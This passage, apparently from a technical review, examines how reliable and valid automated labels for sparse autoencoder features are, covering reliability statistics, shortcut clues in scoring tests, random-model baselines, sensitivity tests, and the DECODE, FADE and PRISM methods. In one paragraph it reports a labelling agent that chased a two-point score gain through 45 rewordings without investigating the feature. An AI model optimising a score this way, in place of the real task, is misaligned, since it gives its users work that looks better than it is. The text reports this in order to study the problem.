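In experiments on reliability alone, van der Ben and colleagues scored features again and again while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used an SAE with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M, a small model, and one with 65,536 features for Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model. Between 100 and 267 features entered each comparison. The changes were:

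- the example corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
- the random draw of ten snippets from a feature's top hundred, repeated five times
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. To measure reliability, the researchers used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

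$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance among repeated scores of the same feature is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Under the convention used here, 0.75 is good and anything below 0.50 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ more than scores of different features do. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first, then for Apertus.

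| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, so these scores seem to depend on what the label means. This result may slightly overstate their reliability, because Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even under rewording. Every score had poor reliability on both models when the corpus or the sample drawn changed.

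Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on computer code may simply be specialised. But scores also failed to repeat between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. The researchers attribute this to random variation in which snippets the corpus supplies.

A feature's label can also change from one corpus to another while its score stays similar. One Apertus feature had four labels, each written and tested on a different corpus: headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language in the GitHub code. All four simulation scores were between 0.68 and 0.82. Each label predicted the activations in its own corpus fairly well, but the four labels would put the feature into four different themes.

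The draw results are the most surprising, since all the snippets come from the same top hundred. One Pythia feature was labeled five times, and each label was about algebraic equations and variable assignments, with nearly the same wording. Its detection score was 0.65 each time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Similar labels therefore don't imply similar scores, and van der Ben and colleagues found the same across their experiments.

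Some of this variation probably comes from the experiment itself. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, although chance differences should largely cancel out over more than 200 features. On Apertus, the same two draws averaged 0.46 and −0.13. All five draws rank in the same order on both models, for simulation and for purity. Something common to each draw, perhaps the order of the texts, seems to have moved all the scores together, and the ICC counts this as variation within features. The printed simulation prompt also calls for one number per text, although the paper describes predictions for each token, so the simulation figures may not apply to OpenAI's version of the test.

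Detection doesn't have this problem. Its average on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, and on Apertus it was 0.60 every time. Although the averages were stable, the ICCs of 0.18 and 0.07 show that the ranking of individual features changed from draw to draw. The features' scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, and misjudging one of the twenty snippets changes a score by that much. A test with more snippets would probably be more repeatable.

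A comparison of rankings shows what this means for selecting features. For each pair of draws, van der Ben and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring features, $A$ and $B$, and measured their overlap:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They then divided this overlap by the overlap expected from random lists, so a ratio of 1 is chance. A shift that affects all features equally can't change these lists, so the comparison avoids one weakness of the ICC. For simulation, the ratio was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. For detection, it was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. At these ratios, the lists shared fewer than one feature in ten. When only the wording of the labels changed, the detection lists shared about nine in ten.

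Building a theme from the best-scoring labels could therefore give a largely different set of features if the random seed changed. Comparing whole dictionaries is also risky. In the same experiments, the choice between three SAE designs explained less of the variance than the four procedural changes combined, for every score on both models. The design choice's share was largest for detection on Apertus, for which the paper gives two figures, 11% and 15%.

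These experiments cover one layer per model, one scorer and tests with few snippets, and van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the results hold everywhere. They recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and reporting the ICC or the overlap. A published score from a single draw doesn't show how much the score would change with another draw.

### Passing the test without the label

Some direct evidence supports the validity of the scores. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 labels described individual snippets. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection and 0.32 with embedding. Real labels also tended to score higher than labels assigned to features at random, with medians of about 0.75 compared with 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection.

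However, a test can contain clues to the right answer that are unrelated to the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues in 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had cut the activating snippets to 17 tokens around the token where the feature fires most strongly, so that token was the ninth in 91.3% of them. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and the words and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked.

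| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yes if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Decide by the number of marks | 0.969 |
| Language models with the label | 0.838 |

The second rule works because the non-activating snippets had more marks than the activating ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in non-activating snippets were in random places, the first rule would score 0.880, which is still above the language models' average. The second rule doesn't depend on where the marks are.

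Other pipelines contain different clues to the right answer. The current version of Delphi no longer centres its snippets by default, but it always marks the same position in the non-activating ones. A rule that checks this position scored 0.978 on snippets that Chen built with Delphi's code. Delphi also reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already received 10 of the test's 50 activating snippets. In OpenAI's neuron data, the five texts with the strongest activations come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

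None of this shows that the language models used the clues. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the texts. In the Neuronpedia data, the middle-token clue pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 snippets per scorer, and the scorers mostly judged these correctly. But the scorers tended to do better on features where the number of marks was informative, and Chen leaves open whether they used that number or those features were just easier to judge.

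Chen tested whether the clues change which features score well, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. For 49 features, Jev's simulation scores averaged 0.478 on the Neuronpedia snippets and 0.331 on longer passages cut at random positions. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, so the ranking stayed broadly similar. A score's absolute level therefore depends on how the snippets are prepared, but Chen found no proof that published rankings are wrong.

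The new passages also allow a fairer test of whether labels help. When Chen shuffled the labels among the features, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and the score of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were clearly using the content of the labels. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without the label, because 0.84 means little if counting marks gives 0.97.

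Even on the new passages, the test could not reliably identify the better of two labels. Chen had Jev score all 105 Neuronpedia labels for the 49 features and compared the scores from two halves of the same test set. The best label for a feature differed between the halves in 25% of cases for one set of texts and 31% for the other. With about ten passages per feature, a small difference in score is weak grounds for choosing between, say, a surface label and a content label.

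### Scores on random models and random dictionaries

Even a correct label can be of little use for understanding the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They labeled 100 features from each SAE with Llama 3.1 70B and scored the labels by fuzzing.

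For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise, so the test doesn't give everything a high score. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This agrees with an earlier Anthropic result, in which scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

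A network with random weights can produce features that can be labeled because it still responds fairly consistently to a given word. An SAE can find a direction for "explains" in such a network, an explainer can label it "the word 'explains'", and a scorer can use that label to predict the activations almost perfectly. The label is correct, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a concept of explanation.

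Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does tell the two kinds of model apart. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_v$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $v$ in its top examples, and then the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

A feature that fires only on "explains" has zero entropy, and one that fires on many different words has high entropy. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. A dictionary full of single-word features can therefore have an excellent average score even if more abstract features are missing. Heap and colleagues say that some SAE features clearly come from what the model has learned, but that average scores are a poor way to find out which.

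Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the first, the decoder directions $d_i$ were random and stayed fixed, while the encoder learned as usual.
- In the second, the directions could move during training, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points.
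- In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder could learn.

The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They also scored close to ordinary SAEs on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability scores come from a single training run, so they can't show how much of the 0.03 difference is due to chance.

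The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, combining about twenty at a time, and checked how many of the directions an SAE could find. When the directions varied realistically in frequency, three of the four SAE types found only 7–9% of them, nearly all among the most frequent, even though the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, the fourth type, found 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, but BatchTopK, a variant that sets the limit across a batch of tokens, closely matched only 3 directions. The failure is therefore common but depends on the SAE's design.

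The restricted SAEs are only partly random. A label describes where a feature fires, which depends on the encoder. The encoder learned freely in the first two versions, so good label scores there are not very surprising. In the second version, training could also supply up to 36% of a direction's squared length. An SAE without any training does much worse. Paulo and colleagues obtained median scores of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection for one, barely above the 0.51 for random labels.

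The scores can therefore reveal a dictionary that has learned nothing, but not one in which only the decoder directions are arbitrary. This matters for grouping features into themes because $d_i$ determines what a feature adds to the reconstruction. In the first restricted version, two features could both have accurate labels about contract law even though the angle between their decoder directions was random.

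### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score can mean that the explainer described a clear pattern badly or that there was no pattern to describe, and the usual tests can't separate the two. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) responds by leaving out the label and testing whether someone who has seen a few activating snippets can recognise another.

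In their main test, intruder detection, the scorer receives five snippets and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the snippets activate the feature, while the intruder activates only other features. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The intruder has about as many marks as the activating snippets have on average, which should make it harder to identify by counting marks.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Human accuracy averaged 64%, rising to 78% when the activating snippets came from the strongest tenth of activations. Accuracy exceeded 80% for a third of the features and fell below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results for each feature had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human results. In a comparison on 40 features, two people's results had a correlation of 0.87.

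A second, cheaper test uses an embedding model. It takes one activating snippet $q_+$ and measures whether it is closer to other activating snippets $e_i^+$ than to non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q_+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q_+, e_i^-)\right)$$

A matching calculation for a non-activating snippet gives $\Delta_-$, and the score is an AUC computed from the two. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human intruder detection after Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model to take the marks into account, and 0.42 without this training.

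Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder detection, compared with only 0.48 for detection scores. A high fuzzing score may therefore owe as much to a feature's consistent examples as to a well-written label. Running an intruder test alongside label scoring helps to separate the two. If people can find the intruder but the label scores badly, a better label should help. If both results are poor, as one would expect for the 155 of 200 sampled features that Meng and colleagues found incoherent, rewording the label is unlikely to help.

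Tests that leave out the label can also check whether a feature means the same thing at different activation strengths. Paulo and Belrose showed Llama 3.1 70B five snippets that all activated the same feature, four from one tenth of the activations and an intruder from another, and asked it to find the intruder. When the four were among the strongest activations and the intruder was among the weakest, Llama found it 51% of the time. If the feature only marked whether one concept was present, Llama should have found it about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

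Intruder detection doesn't show whether a particular label is right. Single-word features from a random model would probably pass the test, since it is easy to pick out the one snippet that doesn't have "explains" marked when the other four do. The test also relies on activating text, so it can miss features whose role is clearer from their effect on the model's output.

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for such features. They strengthen a feature while the model generates text, then measure how much more probable a description of the feature's effect becomes given that text. Features from a trained SAE scored higher on this test than those from an untrained one, and features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on average than those with high ones. A feature that scores low on the usual tests may therefore still have a describable role, and discarding every low-scoring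 label could remove features that belong in a theme.

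## When a label fits its examples but not the feature

A label can summarize the snippets in the explainer's prompt fairly and still misdescribe the feature. In a project for SPAR, a research program, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how often this happens. They compared Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,384 entries to what they could find out about each feature by hand. By their standard, a good label covers most of a feature's activations, including weak ones and edge cases. It also has clear limits, mentions any clear effect the feature has on the model's output, and takes no more than two short sentences.

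Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and two were factually wrong. Another seven described patterns in the input, although the feature was easier to explain by its effect on the next word. The last three were unclear or too long. One of these used 89 words to describe days of the week and time ranges, where "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. With only 50 features sampled, the failure rate for the whole dictionary could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also judged the labels themselves, using a standard they had set.

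An unclear label is mostly a nuisance, because readers can see the problem. Labels with the other errors look just like correct ones in a list. The table has a real example of each. The first is from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), and the others are from Parkhamchuk and Payne.

| Error | Label | What a closer look found |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "belt" | The feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" |
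| Too narrow | "The phrase 'so far'" | It also fires on "thus far" and "to date" |
| Wrong | The preposition "on" | It fires on nouns to do with television |
| Right about the input only | Patterns in the preceding text | It anticipates a next word related to applications |

Anyone grouping features by label would probably put the first feature under clothing and the third under grammar. The "so far" label does less harm, because the feature would still fall under a theme about expressions of time. The last label may be accurate but incomplete, and grouping by it would leave the feature out of a theme about applications.

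### Strong examples and weak firings

Parkhamchuk and Payne report that lower-strength activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the top examples. An explainer given only top examples therefore bases its label on a tiny and unusual fraction of the feature's activations. For the "explains" feature on Neuronpedia, twenty top examples would cover only 0.13% of the activations in the site's sample.

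The strongest examples also tend to have more in common than the feature requires. Suppose that, for the invented comma feature, a condition adds 7 to the encoder's total, a legal subject adds 5, and the offset is −5. A condition in a recipe then gives a strength of 2, a legal sentence without a condition gives 0, and a legal sentence with a condition gives 7. The top examples will all be legal, although the feature can fire without a legal subject and a legal subject alone doesn't make it fire. The explainer can't infer this from the top examples because they all have both properties.

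A feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires, so it is reasonable to ignore the weakest firings. But any claim about the theme should then be limited to strong firings too.

Sometimes a label doesn't fit even a feature's strongest examples. In a small, informal test on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote labels from each feature's top five examples, and another model tried to use them to recognize examples 6 to 15. Average detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. The label for feature 62551 was about the word "Redbubble" and common function words in instructions for using Redbubble, a print-on-demand platform. The top three examples discuss selling on Redbubble, but the fourth looks like the questions page of a shop that sells honey, the seventh is a note about a software bug fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article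 about an Indian bandit.

A second label for this feature, based on a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the same top examples, was about product listings and selling guides. It fits the honey shop but not the bug fix or the bandit. Labels made this way also scored near chance on average. The features themselves may be the problem. Meng and colleagues found no coherent pattern in most of the features they sampled from the same model, and if a feature's top examples have no common pattern, no label can predict the next ten.

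### Careful labels with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers label features by hand to find out whether more careful work would produce better labels. The researchers could enter their own texts on Neuronpedia and amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent, a language model that could run similar tests and revise its label. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored the labels. The table gives average scores in percent for the 27 features that had all three kinds of label.

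| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 |

The researchers' label had the best average score for only one feature. The two main possible explanations are that the scorer penalizes careful labels because it misinterprets their qualifications, and that many features have no simple description, which would limit every method's score. Parkhamchuk and Payne treat the results as weak evidence for the second explanation, although they also describe the first problem.

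The second reading can't easily explain the gap between the researchers' scores and Delphi's, because both labeled the same features. If a feature has no simple description, Delphi's label should score poorly too. For the "so far" feature, for example, Delphi's label scored 97.5% on detection, while the researchers' label, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The longer label still includes "so far", so a scorer that applied it properly should have accepted almost all the snippets it accepted with the shorter one. For the feature that predicts words about applications, the researchers' label scored 55% and Delphi's 85.5%, but the test favors Delphi's label here because detection measures only where a feature fires.

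The ceiling may still be real. For the five features that concentrated at least half of their activation on a single token, the best of the three labels averaged 91.6%. For the five most diffuse features, where no token accounted for as much as a tenth of the activation, the best averaged 76.7%. Groups of five are very small, but the scorer's tendency to mark down labels with qualifications can't explain why Delphi's labels also did worse on the diffuse features. Some of the researchers' labels may also have been worse than they seemed, since nobody judged them blind.

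The agent's behavior shows the risk of using scores as a target. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests and then tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a two-point gain, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. Choosing labels this way favors wording that suits the scorer, and "so far" would be chosen over the more complete description.

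### DECODE: how much of a dictionary has a usable label

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to separate bad labels from bad features across all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. It shows examples from all four quarters of a feature's activation range, so that users also see weak activations. Beside the examples, it shows three labels, from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and groups the phrases on which these models agree. Each label has scores for detection, fuzzing and embedding.

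Three experts used the system for about two hours each. They first looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then judged whether the labels matched the examples. When the labels didn't match, the experts decided whether the explainers had missed a surface pattern, had missed the context, or had no coherent pattern to find. A classifier learned from these decisions and sorted the remaining features.

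| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy, with no coherent pattern | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Labels miss a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split between two features | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, better explainers could repair the labels of only 5–9% of the features in the dictionary, those with a pattern that the current labels miss. Most failures come from noisy features. This agrees with the results of Meng and colleagues for Gemma 3 27B, although they found a much higher share of incoherent features.

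The totals are less reliable than they look because the experts gave a final category by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, and the classifier supplied the rest. Of the hand-labeled features, only 16, 20 and 25 were noisy. DECODE also chooses difficult or informative features for people to inspect, so the hand-labeled features aren't a random sample and can't be used to estimate the totals directly.

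Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 features, all of which at least one expert had categorized by hand. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 labeled this set independently, and the researcher then settled the final categories. The measure of agreement was macro-F1. For each category, it combines the precision $P$ (the share of features placed there that belong there) with the recall $R$ (the share of features belonging there that were found), and it then averages the five results:

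$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, the three experts' complete results scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41, compared with 0.36 for a rule that used only automatic measures. Judgments made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier may do better on other features, since the reference set contains many difficult ones, but its category for any particular feature is weak evidence.

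The experts and the automatic rule differed little overall, but they made different errors. The rule recognized only 10% of the noisy features and placed 58% of them among the well-explained ones. The experts identified 67–87% of the noisy features but missed more of the good ones. Filtering by score could therefore leave many incoherent features in a theme, even though their labels look fine.

Calling a feature "noisy" is also a judgment, and the experts disagreed mainly about how strictly to separate noisy features from well-explained ones. One of them first rejected the label "missing" for a feature, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted" in the examples. Kim and colleagues suspect that reading the labels first influenced this decision. They also acknowledge that features with several meanings, or with a clear role only in the output, may need their own category.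 Some features judged noisy may therefore have a function that the examples don't show.

### Feature sensitivity

All the checks so far begin with texts on which the feature fires, so they can't measure its sensitivity. Measuring it requires new texts that fit the pattern. A language model can write these from the label, but if the feature stays inactive on them, the label may be wrong or the feature may be insensitive.

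In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test a feature's sensitivity without using its label. They collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and ask GPT-4.1 mini to write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

In early trials, the model's new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the prompt included an automatic label with the snippets than when it included the snippets alone. Tian and colleagues think this was because some labels were too general and imprecise.

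They applied the test to a dictionary of about one million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. A feature can have an excellent label score and still miss half the texts that resemble its examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features, but by these figures it is a small minority.

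The new texts do seem to fit. People compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real activating examples of the same feature, and rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable". They also judged real activating examples, without knowing which texts were real, and gave 83% of them the same rating. Eight of the high-scoring features had a sensitivity of zero, but for three of these the new texts may have failed because they began too abruptly, with the word that was supposed to activate the feature.

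The 6% figure probably doesn't hold for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded features that had fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens or that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. This left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. Rare features and features that depend on a long context are therefore mostly missing, and the study couldn't measure how they would do.

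Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption could be one reason, since a larger dictionary has more features for specific cases, which can fire in place of a general one. The features grouped under a theme such as "harmful requests" may therefore remain inactive on some harmful requests, even if every label describes its examples well.

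Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used a stricter test, in which a feature that fires on a text should also fire on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and grouped the features by how often they fire. Among rare features, which they define as those that fire on 0.5–5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $K$, the number of features allowed to fire at once, rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made little difference.

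The TopK cutoff is the cause, because a feature just above it can drop out when a paraphrase slightly changes the activation values. The features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues raised the sensitivity of the rare features by 8.83 percentage points with a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors.

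Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend: their dictionaries that allowed more features to fire had higher sensitivity. The tests, models and types of SAE all differ, so it isn't clear which trend is more general. A paraphrase may also remove the word a feature responds to. The "so far" feature should stop firing when the phrase is replaced with "until now", so a low paraphrase score would be evidence against a content label but not against a surface label.

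### FADE: separating bad labels from bad features

Puri and colleagues use four measures whose combination can indicate what has gone wrong:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes texts from the label, and the test compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random texts.
- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates natural texts for the concept in the label, and the test compares activations on texts with and without it.
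- **Purity.** This is the average precision described earlier. It falls when other material also activates the feature strongly.
- **Faithfulness.** The researchers amplify or reverse the feature while the model writes, and measure how much more often the concept appears in the output.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, in which 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation:

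$$G = |2 \cdot \text{AUC} - 1|$$

Given the label "belt", a language model would presumably write about leather belts and fashion, which wouldn't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Natural texts that strongly activate the feature contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. This combination suggests that the feature is fine and the label needs to be more precise. Another feature reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. Its clarity and purity are both lower, and it would still react to those other words even if the label described "each" more precisely.

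For layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues compared their own labels for neurons and for SAE features. The SAE features scored higher on responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61), but lower on clarity (0.57 against 0.67). They attribute the lower clarity to SAE features being more specific, which makes it harder to write a label precise enough to activate them. Clarity was lower still in larger dictionaries. For Neuronpedia's labels, it fell from 0.43 with about 16,000 features to 0.29 with about 65,000.

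Better labeling helps somewhat. In the smaller dictionary, Puri and colleagues' labels scored 0.57 for clarity, compared with 0.43 for Neuronpedia's, although the team had used the same measures to improve its prompts. Adding more worked examples to the prompt and using a stronger explainer model brought small further gains.

Low clarity can result from a bad label or from a feature with poor sensitivity. Testing sensitivity without the label can help distinguish the two. If the feature fires reliably on new texts modeled on its examples but not on texts written from its label, the label is probably too broad or wrong. If it fires on neither, rewriting the label is unlikely to be enough.

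### Labels built from output effects

Labeling the features that help predict the next word requires a different kind of evidence. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use two methods to generate labels from a feature's effect on the model's output. VocabProj ranks tokens in the same way as the top logits described earlier and gives the explainer the 50 tokens at each end. TokenChange holds the feature at a high strength while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores rise or fall the most on average.

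One feature they describe fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and makes words related to war more likely in the output. Together, these effects suggest that the feature is for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating examples would put it under business, while one based only on the output would put it under armed conflict.

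Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods with two tests, one for what activates a feature and one for how the feature affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge had to use the label to pick out the text generated with this feature amplified from texts generated with two other features amplified. Labels from activating examples usually did better on the first test, and labels from output effects did better on the second, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results, although the output test was noisy.

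The two kinds of label often differ even when both are useful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from activating examples with VocabProj labels for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the label from examples. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and in the remaining 13% they had no clear connection. In the last two groups, which make up more than a third of these features, the theme could depend on whether the label describes the feature's inputs or its outputs.

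Output labels are also limited, because they can name only effects that are visible in individual tokens. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features whose top ten output tokens form a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met their criteria. These percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, but features with a coherent group did tend to affect their top token more. Liu and Deng paired them with comparable features that lacked such a group, and in 88–100% of pairs, switching off the feature with the group changed the score of its own top token more.

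In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had a coherent group of output tokens, while more than half did in the last layers. Many early features did match a coherent group of input tokens, though. Features with neither kind of group could still have a function, such as changing which earlier words the next layer draws information from. The activating examples and a list of output tokens might not reveal this.

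### PRISM: several labels for one feature

If a feature responds to several things, a single label has to leave some of them out or become vague. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each feature five labels. The method collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the feature's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group. OpenAI had described one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

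PRISM gives each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels. The best of the five had an average AUC of 0.85 for separating texts that fit the label from other texts, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. But choosing the best of five gives PRISM an advantage. When Kopf and colleagues assigned labels at random, the best of five still reached 0.65, while the average was 0.52. The five real labels averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's.

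PRISM brought no clear improvement for SAE features. On Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.54, against 0.58 for labels that Gur-Arieh and colleagues built from both activating examples and output effects. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and neither result is clearly better than chance. PRISM's five labels for a Gemma Scope feature also tended to be more alike than its labels for a neuron, so many of these features may have one main subject among their strongest activations.

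PRISM uses only the top 1% of activations, so it can't reveal a second meaning that appears only at lower strengths. It would probably miss the recipes that weakly activate the invented comma feature, and all five labels could still be about law. When the five labels differ, the feature may belong in several themes, and the theme counts will then add up to more than the number of features in the dictionary.

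## Why many features are labelled as punctuation or syntax

Labels such as "commas", "sentence-final periods" and "the word 'the'" are common in SAE dictionaries, and the same one may appear many times. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 features that fire on "the" in a single layer of one public dictionary. Anyone looking for themes may want to discard such labels as clutter, but a surface label can come about in three ways:

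- The feature detects a token or a grammatical form, and the label is right.
- The feature tracks something about the preceding text but fires at a comma or full stop, where models can store such information. The label names only the place.
- The explainer found no pattern in the examples and named the most common token in them.

The label looks the same in each case. The experts who used DECODE found some explainer-written labels that missed a surface pattern and others that missed the context.

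Some features for surface properties, such as punctuation and syntax, are to be expected because an ordinary SAE has to reproduce the activation at every token, and that activation contains information about the token's identity and grammatical role. A heavily formatted example corpus can produce more labels of this kind.

### Testing a label about commas

Suppose a feature is labelled "commas", but most of its top examples come from legal texts. The feature might respond to commas or to legal text, and these two explanations predict different firing rates, meaning the share of each kind of token on which it fires.

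| What the feature does | Commas in legal texts | Commas elsewhere | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects commas | High | High | Near zero |
| Tracks legal context, fires at commas | High | Low | Low |
| Follows no pattern | Low | Low | About as low |

The invented comma feature shows why the kind of comma matters too. It fires only on commas that follow an opening condition, whether or not the text is about law. Suppose someone collects 1,000 commas from contracts and statutes, 300 of which follow an opening condition, and another 1,000 from recipes and match reports, 30 of which do. The table shows how many commas the feature fires on.

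| | Legal texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Commas after a condition | 300 of 300 | 30 of 30 |
| All other commas | 0 of 700 | 0 of 970 |
| Total | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

The feature fires on every comma that follows a condition, whatever the subject, and on no other comma. The totals differ by a factor of ten only because legal texts contain more conditions. The feature also fires more strongly in legal texts, with a strength of 7 compared with 2 elsewhere, so strengths are worth recording as well as firing rates. Both "commas" and "legal text" would be poor labels for this feature.

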